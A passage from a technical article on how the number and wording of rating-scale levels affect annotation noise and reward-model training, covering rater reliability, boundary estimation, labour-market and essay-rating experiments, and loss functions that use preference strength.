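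Extra levels also have a break-even point in rating time. Suppose a developer has a fixed number of paid hours, noise dominates, and any time saved would go to collecting more ratings of the same responses. The useful information is then roughly proportional to the number of ratings times 1 − *D*. Seven levels preserve 3.9% more information per rating than five, so they are worth using only if each rating takes less than 3.9% longer. That is seven seconds for a three-minute rating, most of which is spent reading, and 0.4 seconds for a ten-second judgement. Going from two levels to five is worthwhile if each rating takes less than 45% longer.

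### Several raters, same scale

When several raters' scores are averaged, their errors can reveal differences too small for the scale to show otherwise. The two wine responses have true qualities of 0.6 and 0.9, and raters without error would all give both a 3. With an error of 0.75, raters give the better response more 4s and fewer 2s than the other, so the average of many ratings would be 3.22 for the better response and 2.98 for the other. Audio engineers add noise, called *dither*, before rounding for the same reason.

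Rounding makes this averaging a little less efficient. To put the two responses' average ratings two standard errors apart, a developer would need about 50 raters per response if raters could report their impressions exactly, and about 63 if they rounded to the five printed digits.

There is an exact limit for the case where noise dominates. A small rise in true quality slightly changes how often each level comes up. The best way to detect the change is to weight each level by its interval mean, and the information that survives rounding is then a share 1 − *D* of the total. The number of raters therefore has to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *D*):

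| Levels | Raters needed to match 100 unrounded ratings |
|---|---|
| 2 | 157 |
| 3 | 123 |
| 5 | 109 |
| 7 | 105 |

For open-ended questions, where one student's reliability was about 0.43, a single five-level rating preserves about 40% of the variance of true quality. Removing the rounding would raise this to 43%. Averaging three students' five-level ratings would raise it to 66%, while three yes-or-no answers would give 52%. The street ratings need many more people. Parkinson and colleagues calculate that even a perfect model of perceived safety could not correlate above 0.78 with the average of ten ratings, or above 0.87 with the average of twenty.

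The factor of 1.57 for two levels applies only to responses near the boundary between them. When a response is one standard deviation of rater error from the boundary, yes-or-no answers need 2.3 times as many raters as exact impressions. At two standard deviations, they need almost eight times as many, because nearly every rater gives the same answer.

Extra raters add little when noise is small, because they mostly repeat each other's labels. If annotators have a reliability of 0.967, as in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, and all use the same five-level Lloyd–Max scale, only about one in 28 will give a different label to a response in the middle of the middle level. Moving from five levels to seven would reduce a single annotator's total error from 0.110 to 0.076, while eliminating the annotator's noise but keeping five levels would only reduce it to 0.080.

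*A Large Deviations Result for Aggregation of Independent Noisy Observations* (Murayama and Davis, 2011) compares many coarse reports with a few detailed ones. In its model, many sensors observe the same long list of yes-or-no facts, and each sensor gets each fact wrong with probability *p*. The sensors can send only a fixed total number of bits, so the more each one compresses its list, the more sensors can report. The receiver settles each fact by majority vote. When the system is very large and *p* is above 0.211, the best choice is as many sensors as possible, each sending an extremely compressed report. When *p* is below 0.024, no compression is best, and in between, moderate compression is best.

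The wine rater would put about 20% of responses on the wrong side of average, which is close to the upper threshold, and a student judging open-ended questions would misplace about 27%. Even at an error rate of 30%, the formula makes heavy compression worth only about as much as a 27% increase in the number of bits. The model also counts each bit against the budget, whereas an annotation budget mostly pays for reading. Once someone has read a response, a 4 costs about as much to collect as a "yes", so the result doesn't justify limiting all raters to yes-or-no answers.

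### Giving raters different questions

If every rater judges only whether a response is above average, no rater distinguishes good responses from excellent ones. Shan and colleagues propose asking different people different questions. A platform might ask half its users whether an experience was above average and the other half whether it was the best they had ever had.

In their model, an item's quality is its percentile rank, and a question is a curve β(θ) that gives the probability that a rater answers positively about an item of quality θ. The platform collects *k* answers about each item and ranks items by the number of positive ones. Each pair of items scores 1 if the ranking puts them in the right order, −1 if it reverses them and 0 if they tie. The ranking's accuracy is the average score over all pairs.

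Shan and colleagues first prove that two questions are better than one. A designer can replace any curve β with two others and use each for half of the answers:

$$\beta^+=\min(2\beta,\,1),\qquad \beta^-=\max(2\beta-1,\,0)$$

If 30% of people would answer the original question positively about an item, 60% would answer the lenient version positively and nobody would answer the strict version positively. One answer to each version yields 0.6 positives on average, the same as two answers to the original question, but the variance falls from 0.42 to 0.24. Replacing the original question with these two versions never lowers accuracy, whatever weights the platform gives to different pairs. If every pair has some weight, accuracy rises unless the curve was already constant or a perfect step from 0 to 1.

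Taken to its limit, this means a different question for each of the *k* raters. The best questions are then exact steps, where everyone answers "yes" above a certain quality and "no" below it. If all pairs count equally, the steps are evenly spaced at percentile ranks of 1/(*k* + 1), 2/(*k* + 1) and so on, and accuracy is

$$1-\frac{1}{k+1}$$

With four raters, the steps are at the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles. Each rater judges one boundary, and together they form a five-level scale with equal shares. Their accuracy is 0.80, the same as that of a single error-free rater who uses all five levels. Spreading the questions therefore produces a long scale from people who will only answer yes or no. With ten raters, accuracy is 0.909. The best single question that Shan and colleagues found for ten raters reaches about 0.785, and they prove that no single question can exceed 0.853.

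Accuracy improves much faster if each question depends on the earlier answers. The first rater says whether the item is above the median. If so, the next says whether it is in the top quarter, and each further answer halves the remaining range. After *k* answers the accuracy is

$$1-\frac{1}{2^k}$$

When each question is chosen after seeing the previous answer, ten answers give an accuracy of 0.999, the same as 1,023 answers to questions fixed in advance. To reach this accuracy, the platform has to rank items by the whole sequence of answers. If it only counts the positive ones, *k* answers give only *k* + 1 possible scores, and accuracy can't exceed 1 − 1/(*k* + 1). Waiting for each answer before asking the next question is slow, so Shan and colleagues also consider asking questions in batches. Two batches of five answers reach 0.972.

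### What if the steps aren't exact?

These figures assume that raters never misjudge which side of a boundary an item is on. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that real questions produce smooth curves, and present their results as design principles. They do not determine how quickly the gains shrink as the curves become less steep.

If quality and rater error are normally distributed, ten raters can't do better than if each had reported their exact impression and the platform had ranked items by the average. A binary search is limited further because the first answer takes priority in the ranking. If the first rater mistakenly puts an item in the bottom half, no later answer can move it above an item in the top half.

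| Reliability | Limit for ten raters, any scale | Limit for binary search, any number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Ten raters like the one who judged the wine response can't reach 0.909, let alone 0.999. With a hundred of them, ranking by the average of exact impressions would give 0.95, while the binary search would still stay below 0.88. A platform could fix this problem with the binary search by allowing for mistakes and letting later answers overrule an early one, but it couldn't overcome the limit in the middle column.

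The splitting theorem also holds for smooth curves, and Shan and colleagues cite this as a reason their findings don't depend on exact steps. But the theorem assumes that the designer can obtain the two new curves, which require less noisy raters. Suppose the wine rater says whether responses are above average. The lenient question would have to get a "yes" half the time for a response 0.51 below average, and every time for an average one. If the rater moved their boundary down to −0.51 with the same error, they would say "yes" to an average response only 75% of the time. Rewording a question can move a boundary, but there is no obvious reason it should make people's impressions less noisy.

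### When identical boundaries are best

Physicists have studied what happens if the designer can move the boundaries but can't reduce the noise. In *Point singularities and suprathreshold stochastic resonance in optimal coding*, by McDonnell, Stocks and colleagues, the raters are simple threshold devices, a rough model of sensory neurons. Every device receives the same signal plus its own independent noise, and switches on if the total exceeds its threshold. The output is the number of devices that are on. The researchers searched numerically for the thresholds that make this number most informative about the signal.

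Without noise, the best thresholds are spread evenly over the percentiles of the signal, much as Shan and colleagues recommend. As noise increases, the best thresholds form clusters that merge, sometimes abruptly. Above a certain amount of noise, every threshold should be at the signal's mean. For very large arrays, that amount is a standard deviation about 0.91 times the signal's, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.55. McDonnell and colleagues found similar patterns when they measured success by correlation or squared error instead of information.

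The effect appears with just two yes-or-no raters. The figures below show the share of the variance in true quality that the number of "yes" answers preserves. Either both raters place the boundary between "no" and "yes" at the average, or one places it 0.6 standard deviations of perceived quality below the average and the other places it the same distance above.

| Reliability | Both boundaries at the average | Boundaries 0.6 below and above |
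|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Spreading the boundaries apart helps reliable raters a lot and slightly hurts noisy ones. By the same calculation, spreading becomes the better choice above a reliability of about 0.69. Noisy raters already give varied answers to the same question, so spreading adds little detail and moves both boundaries away from the centre, where most responses are.

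When two raters' boundaries are both at the average, raters with a reliability of 0.9 preserve slightly more information than raters who make no errors. Error-free raters with the same boundary always agree, so the second rater is redundant. *Optimal stimulus and noise distributions for information transmission via suprathreshold stochastic resonance* (2007) describes this effect, which researchers discovered in 1999, for arrays of identical thresholds. Error-free raters with separate boundaries preserve even more information, so the effect doesn't make noisy raters desirable.

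Most of the single-rating reliabilities measured for open-ended text are below 0.55. For such judgements, a project limited to yes-or-no answers would probably do best to ask every rater the same question, with a boundary near the middle of the batch. Using questions with different boundaries makes more sense when raters largely agree, as they do on the similarity of two sentences, where the reliability calculated from Li and colleagues' figures is 0.79.

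## Can a designer control where raters put the boundaries?

The designer of an annotation project can't set the top boundary at 1.24 standard deviations above the average, as a circuit designer easily can, because raters place the boundaries themselves. To find out whether a new wording has moved a boundary, the designer has to infer the boundary's position from the ratings.

### Estimating boundaries from ratings

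A designer can estimate the boundaries from the label counts for a whole batch only by assuming how quality is distributed across the responses. If many people rate the same response, the assumption can be weaker, because all the variation then comes from the raters. The psychologist Louis Thurstone's *method of successive intervals*, which dates from the 1930s, assumes only that different people's impressions of one response are normally distributed.

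Suppose 100 people rate two responses on a five-level scale:

| Level | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1% |
| 2 | 14% | 6% |
| 3 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 38% | 49% |
| 5 | 8% | 24% |

For response A, 7% of raters chose level 1, 21% chose level 2 or lower, 54% chose level 3 or lower, and 92% chose level 4 or lower. In a normal distribution, these shares correspond to boundaries at −1.48, −0.81, 0.10 and 1.41 standard deviations from the average impression of A. The same calculation for B gives −2.33, −1.48, −0.61 and 0.71.

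The raters and their boundaries are the same in both cases, so the two lists should differ by a constant, the difference in quality between the responses. The four differences are 0.85, 0.67, 0.71 and 0.70, which average 0.73. The first is larger than the others because it depends on the one person who gave B a 1. If we add 0.73 to each value in B's list and average the two lists, the boundaries are at −1.53, −0.77, 0.11 and 1.42. Level 4 is 1.31 units wide, and level 2 is 0.76.

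The unit here is the spread of different people's impressions of one response, including differences in where they put their boundaries. A strict rater who thinks a response is good and a lenient rater who thinks it is mediocre may both give it a 3, and one rating from each isn't enough to tell which rater is strict.

Preference datasets rarely have 100 ratings of anything. The *graded response model*, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, makes do with fewer per response by fitting all the data together. If θ is a response's true quality and *b*ₖ is a boundary, the chance of a rating above that boundary is

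$$P(\text{rating above } b_k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b_k)}}$$

The number *a* is larger for more consistent raters. If *a* is 2, a response half a unit above a boundary has a 73% chance of a rating above that boundary. The chance of a particular level is the chance of a rating above its lower boundary minus the chance of a rating above its upper one. Software then estimates the response qualities, boundaries and values of *a* that make the observed ratings most probable. Each question in a questionnaire usually has its own boundaries, while in annotation each rater can have their own.

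Adding 1 to every θ and every boundary leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so a designer can't tell from the ratings alone whether a batch was better or its raters were more lenient. To compare two wordings, the designer has to try both on the same responses or assign the wordings at random.

### How unevenly words divide a scale

Many scales label their levels with adverbs, as in "slightly better" and "much better". In 1959 the psychologist Norman Cliff proposed that an adverb multiplies the intensity of the adjective after it, so "slightly" reduces it and "very" increases it. If adverbs worked only this way, a designer could look up the multipliers and calculate the spacing between levels, and labels that mirror each other would have mirrored boundaries.

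Labels in a well-known questionnaire about meaning in life don't behave this way. *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire* (Schutte, Wissing and colleagues, 2016) studied the answers of 601 adults in South Africa, Australia and New Zealand. Five of the questions ask whether people feel their lives have meaning, with seven possible answers from "absolutely untrue" to "absolutely true". The researchers estimated the point at which each pair of neighbouring answers is equally likely. These points aren't quite the boundaries of the graded response model, but the distances between them show how much of the line each answer covers. The distances below are in logits, the log-odds units used for reward in the Bradley–Terry model. The lowest and highest answers have no outer limit.

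| Answer | Width, all five questions | Width, without one question that fitted badly |
|---|---|---|
| "Mostly untrue" | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| "Somewhat untrue" | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| "Can't say true or false" | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| "Somewhat true" | 1.14 | 2.04 |
| "Mostly true" | 1.99 | 3.56 |

"Mostly true" covers seven times as much of the line as "mostly untrue", with or without the badly fitting question. Three quarters of all answers were on the three "true" levels, so the other four levels of the symmetrical scale held only a quarter. When Schutte and colleagues dropped the bad question and merged some of the lower levels, leaving five levels, reliability stayed at 0.85 or 0.86, so the two extra levels had contributed practically nothing to it.

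The estimated points for the same seven answers were out of order on the questionnaire's other five questions, which ask whether people are searching for meaning. The spacing depends on the question as well as the wording of the answers, so measurements of "mostly" in one project may not hold in another.

Engineers who test speech and video have a similar problem with the labels "excellent", "good", "fair", "poor" and "bad". They often report the average rating as a *mean opinion score*, which treats the five words as equally spaced. In one common method for video, viewers mark a point on a line instead of choosing a level. The Video Quality Experts Group's *Subjective Test Plan* (1999) divides a 10 cm line into five equal intervals and puts one of the words beside each, in the language of the country running the test. The form therefore spaces the words equally, regardless of how far apart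 their meanings seem to viewers.

*The Validity of CCIR Quality Indicators Along a Graphical Scale* measured the perceived distances between Dutch quality terms, including translations of the five standard words. The translated words did not divide the scale into equal intervals, and their positions had large standard deviations. An earlier study, *Graphic Scaling of Qualitative Terms* (1986), tested terms in five areas of the United States and Italian terms in Rome. It found that the intervals were "regular" and that meanings varied only slightly with region and culture. But it concluded that the words show order but not distance, and recommended other scales for measuring how far apart two pictures or sounds are.

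The two studies may disagree because Dutch differs from English and Italian, or because they used different standards for what counts as regular. Averages from different countries can't show which explanation is right. *Language Barriers* (Wardah, Koçak Büyüktaş et al., 2025) attributes differences in mean opinion scores between languages to language, perception and the datasets themselves. The multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference has the same problem.

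### New words on a labour market

The best evidence that wording can move boundaries comes from a website where clients hire freelancers. Almost everyone there got top marks, which made the marks nearly useless. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2019) analyses a randomised trial, covering 184,172 jobs, in which the site added one question to its feedback form. Each client saw one of six versions of the question, all with six possible answers, numbered 0 to 5 in the analysis.

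One of the six versions of the rating scale was purely numeric. Another used adjectives, and a third asked clients to compare the freelancer with their expectations. The other three asked for a comparison with an average freelancer. Of these, one also told clients that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score, and one listed the answers in random order. The worded versions were deliberately given more levels for good work than for bad.

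Clients chose the top level in 80.6% of answers on the numeric scale, but in at most 35.8% on any of the worded scales. If their impressions were normally distributed, the top boundary was 0.86 standard deviations below the average impression on the numeric scale and at least 0.36 above it on the worded ones, so the words raised the boundary by at least 1.2 standard deviations. That is about the distance from the middle of a five-level Lloyd–Max scale to its top boundary. Average ratings showed no visible inflation over the following 90 days.

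Promising clients that their answers wouldn't affect the freelancer's score made almost no difference to the average rating, which was 3.78 with the promise and 3.76 without it. Either clients didn't believe the promise or they weren't inflating their ratings mainly to protect the freelancer.

Lower ratings aren't necessarily more informative, so Garg and Johari checked them against later behaviour. On the numeric scale, freelancers whom the client later rehired had averaged 4.85 and the others 4.45. On the scale that simply asked clients to compare the freelancer with an average one, the figures were 4.14 and 3.53. The gap is wider, but the answers are also more spread out. Garg and Johari then used the ratings to predict rehiring by clients they had left out of the analysis. The typical error was 0.346 for the numeric scale and 0.323 to 0.336 for the worded ones. The worded scales reduced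 the error by only 3% to 7%, perhaps because rehiring depends so much on whether the client has more work.

Their main measure was the *learning rate*, or how quickly the chance of putting two freelancers in the wrong order falls as ratings accumulate. With enough ratings, doubling the rate halves the number needed for the same accuracy. Calculating it requires knowing which freelancers are really better. In one version of the analysis, Garg and Johari judged this by the average rating each freelancer received from clients who saw the other versions of the question. They calculated the rate twice, with equally spaced coded values and with the best values they could find.

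| Version of the question | Average answer, 0 to 5 | Learning rate, equal spacing | Learning rate, best coded values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 4.59 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Adjectives | 3.65 | 0.021 | 0.027 |
| Compared with expectations | 3.34 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| Compared with average | 3.76 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| Compared with average, "won't affect score" | 3.78 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| Compared with average, random order | 3.46 | 0.014 | 0.019 |

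Replacing numbers with adjectives more than doubled the learning rate, and choosing better coded values for the adjectives added another 29%. Better coded values added between 8% and 36% for the other worded versions and nothing for the numeric scale.

These rates are less precise than they look. The plain comparison with an average freelancer and the version with the promise used the same answers and had almost the same average, yet their rates were 0.023 and 0.013, a gap nearly as large as the one between numbers and words. All five worded versions beat the numeric one, so the direction of the result is fairly reliable, even though its size is uncertain.

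The best values to assign to the answers are even less certain. For the plain comparison with an average freelancer, they were 1.80, 1.84, 1.88, 2.53, 3.83 and 5. With a different measure of freelancer quality, they became 1.61, 2.14, 3.62, 3.71, 4.91 and 5. The change moved the third answer from 1.88, almost the same as the worst answer, to 3.62, well past the middle of the range. Garg and Johari acknowledge that their method depends strongly on the estimates of true quality.

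The order of the answers, which was random, also affected which one clients chose, and this limits what wording can do. Clients chose whichever answer came first 25.2% of the time and each of the others 14% to 17% of the time. If the whole excess came from clients who took the first answer without reading, they made up about one in ten. Others may have read from the top and stopped at the first answer that seemed about right.

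### Paid raters and short essays

The trial had no independent measure of how good the freelancers were. Garg and Johari's second experiment used ten paragraphs from essays written for an English proficiency test, which experts had already scored from 1 to 5, with two paragraphs at each score. They shortened the essays, then improved the best ones and made the worst ones worse to keep the differences clear. About 500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, rated all ten for language and coherence, each using one of five scales.

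| Words on the scale | Learning rate, equal spacing | Learning rate, best coded values |
|---|---|---|
| abysmal, awful, bad, excellent, phenomenal | 0.077 | 0.079 |
| awful, poor, fair, great, phenomenal | 0.058 | 0.069 |
| abysmal, awful, bad, poor, mediocre | 0.051 | 0.059 |
| abysmal, poor, mediocre, good, phenomenal | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| fair, good, great, excellent, phenomenal | 0.034 | 0.043 |

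The scale whose labels were all "fair" or better came last, although scales that leaned towards praise had worked well on the labour market. One possible explanation is that most of the freelancers did decent work, whereas the essays were spread evenly from terrible to good, so workers had to call the terrible ones "fair". The wording has to suit the range of quality in the material, just as the boundaries in Lloyd–Max design have to suit the distribution of the data.

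The scale with nothing between "bad" and "excellent" came first, which is harder to explain, and few designers would have chosen it. The second and fourth scales look almost interchangeable, yet one had a learning rate a third higher than the other. With ten paragraphs and about 100 workers per scale, some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, the best-worded scale had more than twice the learning rate of the worst, while the best coded values added 2% to 26%.

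Intuition is a poor guide here, so it makes sense to test candidate wordings. Garg and Johari also do this in their work on two-level scales, using data from paid raters to build a rating system close to the theoretical best. A small pilot can detect a fairly large shift. If one wording puts 25% of responses on the top level and another puts 35% there, the top boundary has moved by about 0.3 standard deviations. With responses randomly assigned to wordings, about 170 independent ratings per wording would make that 10-point difference equal to two standard errors.

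### Strict raters and raters who like the extremes

Even when the wording is well tested, raters differ in where they place the boundaries. A strict rater places them all too high. A rater who favors the extremes places the boundaries too close together, so more responses fall on the end levels.

Suppose that 0.16 of the 0.5625 error variance for the person who rated the wine response comes from stable differences in strictness between raters. Removing those differences would raise reliability from 0.64 to 0.71. On a five-level Lloyd–Max scale, the total error would fall from 0.41 to 0.34, roughly three times the improvement from switching to seven levels.

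Projects usually try to prevent these differences with written rubrics, example responses and calibration rounds. A *rubric* describes what a response needs to earn each level. The worded answers on the labour market were a very short rubric, and their effect on the top boundary is the clearest measurement of how rubrics can shift boundaries. An *anchor example* is a response labelled with its correct level. A typical 3 doesn't show raters where level 3 begins or ends, so it is probably better to show them the best response that is still a 3 and the worst that is already a 4.

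In a calibration round, raters all score the same responses and then discuss their differences. The effect of this step alone is hard to judge from preference datasets, because projects such as HelpSteer2 made several changes at once. Raters can also agree more without rating better, because a badly chosen anchor gives them all the same wrong boundary.

A calibration round is useful even if nobody changes their mind, because it measures each rater's strictness. Strictness can also be estimated from each rater's average over their ordinary work, but that average depends partly on which responses they were assigned. In the example, subtracting it would add more error than it removed until the rater had judged about nine randomly assigned responses. If everyone rates the same responses and the panel's average is reliable, three are enough for the subtraction to help. Twenty shared responses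 estimate strictness about as precisely as seventy random ones.

Subtracting each rater's average rating doesn't correct for differences in how often raters use the extremes. Suppose one rater has the Lloyd–Max boundaries for a normal distribution, at ±0.38 and ±1.24, and another has boundaries half as far out. Both have an average rating of 3, but the first rates 11% of responses a 5, while the second rates 27% a 5. The average perceived quality of those responses is 1.72 for the first rater and 1.23 for the second. If each rates half of the data and training uses the same coded values for both, the lowest possible distortion is 0.141. Using separate values for each rater reduces it to 0.110.

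These separate values depend on each rater's boundaries, which developers can estimate with the graded response model. If the distribution of quality is known, 100 randomly assigned responses give an estimate of the first rater's top boundary with a standard error of 0.17. With 20 responses, the standard error is 0.37, more than half the distance of 0.62 between the two raters' top boundaries. Pulling the estimates towards the average of all raters is safer for people who have rated only a few responses. Developers can also learn boundaries while training the reward model, or try to fix one in advance by defining "slightly better" as 75% agreement among raters.

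Asking raters to compare responses cancels out differences in how strict they are, but not in how readily they choose extreme ratings. A rater who says "much better" when others say "better" does so whichever response they prefer.

### What recoding can't repair

Developers can set coded values exactly and revise them whenever they get a better estimate of the boundaries, whereas wording has to be right before collection and moves boundaries only roughly. But recoding can't add distinctions that the raters didn't make. In the last example, the rater who likes the extremes puts a quarter of the responses in each end level, so even the best possible coded values leave a distortion of 0.140, compared with 0.080 for the other rater.

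The numeric scale on the labour market is a more severe case. With 80.6% of answers in the top level, about 65% of all pairs of answers tie there, and no choice of numbers can separate them. With 35.8% in the top level, 13% of pairs tie there. Using the other measure of quality, Garg and Johari found that the best coded values for the numeric scale were 1.31, 1.33, 1.44, 1.45, 3.49 and 5. The values for the four lowest answers are practically the same, but few clients had chosen any of those answers.

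## Do finer preference labels train better reward models?

Most developers drop the strength of a preference before training, so the extra levels can't improve their reward models. To use it, they need a *loss function* (the formula that training minimises) in which "slightly better" and "much better" have different effects. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three such loss functions that developers have tried and proposes another. Each is based on its own assumption about how far apart the levels are.

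### Four ways to use "slightly better"

Let *d* be the reward of the response the rater preferred minus the reward of the other one, and σ the logistic function. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training minimises −log σ(*d*), however strong the preference is.

For Llama 2, Meta tried subtracting a *margin m* from the reward gap. The margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better":

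$$-\log\sigma(d-m)$$

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by a *weight w* of 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

$$-w\log\sigma(d)$$

A *soft label* replaces the rater's choice with a probability *p* that people prefer that response. Apple's researchers used this method in 2024, and Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as typical values for four strengths:

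$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

*Ordinal regression* works like the graded response model, with the reward gap in place of true quality. Training learns the boundaries between levels along with the rewards, and the loss depends on the two boundaries around the reported level:

$$-\log\left[\sigma(b_{\text{upper}}-d)-\sigma(b_{\text{lower}}-d)\right]$$

Suppose a rater calls the wine response that warns against hot water "slightly better" than the one that doesn't. The table shows the loss for this label at three possible reward gaps. The ordinal boundaries, at 0.5 and 1.5, are invented for the example.

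| Method | Loss at a gap of 0 | Loss at a gap of 1 | Loss at a gap of 3 | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 | none, larger is always better |
| Margin of 1 | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.13 | none, larger is always better |
| Weight of 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 | none, larger is always better |
| Soft label of 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Ordinal regression | 1.63 | 1.41 | 2.24 | 1.00 |

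Only changes within a row are comparable, because the formulas have different starting points. When the rater saw only a small difference, training with a margin or a weight still keeps pushing the two responses' scores apart. With a soft label or ordinal regression, a score gap of 3 gives a higher loss than a gap of 1.

The margins treat adjacent levels as one unit of reward apart. How much that matters depends on the scale of the rewards, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix. Wang and colleagues' best reward model gave benchmark responses rewards from −33.5 to 2.7, a range so wide that a margin of 1 has little effect. Weighting doesn't require distances between levels, but it counts one "much better" label as much as three "slightly better" labels. The soft labels are evenly spaced as probabilities but correspond to reward gaps of 0.62, 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94, so the step between the top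 two levels is two and a half times the step between the bottom two. Ordinal regression estimates the spacing from the data but still assumes that rater noise follows a logistic distribution.

The methods also differ when raters disagree. If one rater says that A is much better and another says that B is slightly better, training on direction alone gives A and B equal rewards. The other methods reach their lowest loss when A's reward exceeds B's by 0.41 with soft labels of 0.95 and 0.75, 1.0 with margins, 1.1 with weights, and about 1.2 with ordinal boundaries at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5.

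### What strength added to human comparisons

Wang and colleagues tested some of these methods on well-matched data, in which the same people had both rated and compared the same responses. They trained reward models from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of responses, each with an agreed better one. Its overall score is the average accuracy on chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

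| Training data | Started from Llama | Started from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Comparisons with margins | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Comparisons with weights | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Weighting the pairs by strength added 1.2 points for reward models that started from Llama and 1.0 for those that had already learned from ratings. Margins added nothing in one case and 0.3 in the other. With this many pairs, a score near 92% has a standard error of about half a point. The gain from weighting is therefore probably real, but the gap between ratings and weighted comparisons could easily be chance. Among the models that started from Llama, the weighted model was more accurate than the direction-only model on hard chat (83.5% against 80.3%) but less accurate on reasoning (96.0% against 97.9%).

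Giving more weight to "much better" labels may have helped because it reduces the influence of mistaken labels, rather than because it captures preference strength. Raters are more likely to identify the better response when the difference is large. A scheme that ignored strength but gave more weight to reliable labels might do just as well.

In early experiments, Wang and colleagues also derived preferences from the ratings by subtracting one score from the other. Bradley–Terry models trained on these preferences were weaker than those trained on direct comparisons, as one might expect given that raters consistently preferred one response in so many of the pairs with equal scores.

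The most detailed labels in the dataset, raters' written justifications for each preference, did not help. Wang and colleagues trained models to write such a justification before naming the better response. These models scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for similar models that learned only to name the better response.

Preference strength also made almost no difference in *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a test judged by GPT-4-Turbo, the models scored 52.8 with direction only, 52.6 with margins and 52.9 with weights. Each score has a margin of error of almost three points.

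### Why unbiased labels would favour finer scales

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give a theoretical reason to expect more from finer labels. They use the soft-label loss and code every label as a number *Z* from 0 to 1. A two-level scale has the values 0 and 1, a three-level scale adds 0.5 for a tie, and a five-level scale might also have 0.25 and 0.75. Let *z* be the share of the population that would prefer the first response. Their only assumption about raters is that the labels for a pair are right on average, whatever the scale:

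$$E[Z]=z$$

Suppose 65% of people would prefer the wine response with the warning. On a two-level scale, 65% of the labels must be 1 and the rest 0, which is what Bradley–Terry training already assumes. On a three-level scale, where a tie counts as 0.5, the same average label could come from 30% 1s and 70% ties, since 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

Liu and colleagues call this the "wisdom of the crowd", after a contest that Francis Galton reported in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Individual errors cancel like this only if people don't share a bias. If most raters favour long responses, averaging their labels won't remove that bias.

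Under the assumption, every scale trains the same reward model if the data is unlimited, because the soft-label loss is linear in *Z* and only the average label matters. Finer labels can therefore help only by reducing the number of pairs needed. To show that they do, Liu and colleagues use *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how easily a family of models can fit noise:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,E\left[\max_{h}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i\,\ell(Z_i,h_i)\right]$$

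Here *ℓ* is the loss on pair *i*, *h*ᵢ is the prediction of model *h* for that pair, and each *ε*ᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The maximum is over all the reward models that training could produce. If there is always some model that matches the random signs well, the complexity is high, and good results on the training data are weaker evidence of good results on new pairs.

The proof uses a random draw to turn each fine label into a coarse one. A label of 0.75 becomes 1 with probability 75% and 0 otherwise, so the fine label is the average of the coarse labels it could produce. The sum in the formula is linear in the labels, and the maximum of linear functions is convex, so replacing random coarse labels with their average can't increase the expected maximum. For the same number of pairs, any unbiased scale therefore has a complexity no higher than that of a two-level scale.

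The theorem doesn't imply that more levels are always better. If the population is evenly split on a pair, every label can be 0.5 on a scale with the values 0, 0.5 and 1. A scale with 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 has more levels but no 0.5, so the labels for this pair have to vary to average 0.5. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the benefit or account for the cost of each label.

Real raters probably don't satisfy the assumption exactly. Suppose people's impressions of the difference between the wine responses follow a normal distribution, and 65% of them favour the response with the warning. If raters call a tie whenever the perceived difference is less than half a standard deviation, about 45% of labels will favour the warning, 36% will be ties and 19% will favour the other response. The average label is then 0.63. If raters call a tie up to a full standard deviation, the average falls to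 0.59. Fixed boundaries pull the average towards 0.5, and the effect is stronger when people choose ties more readily.

Liu and colleagues suggest defining the levels for raters, with "slightly better" meaning that 75% of the population would prefer the response. A developer could then use 0.75 as the coded value. But their own figures for this level vary, since they use 0.8 in their experiments and give 70% as an example in their conclusion. Preference rates of 70%, 75% and 80% correspond to reward gaps of 0.85, 1.10 and 1.39. The definition also requires raters to predict other people's preferences instead of stating their own, which may introduce new errors.

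### Simulated labels with two, three and five levels

To test the theory, Liu and colleagues used a public collection of about 77,000 pairs. They took each population share from an existing 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same collection. Its probabilities were mostly close to 1, so they divided its reward gaps by 6.67 to imitate the weaker preferences in human datasets. For example, this lowered the probability for a gap of 4 from 98% to 65%.

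They then rounded each probability at random to one of the two nearest levels, with odds chosen so that the rounded value equaled the original probability on average. The five-level scale had the values 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and the continuous labels were the probabilities themselves. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, on each set of labels in five runs. The last column of the table uses the *hinge loss*, which stops decreasing once the gap exceeds a fixed size.

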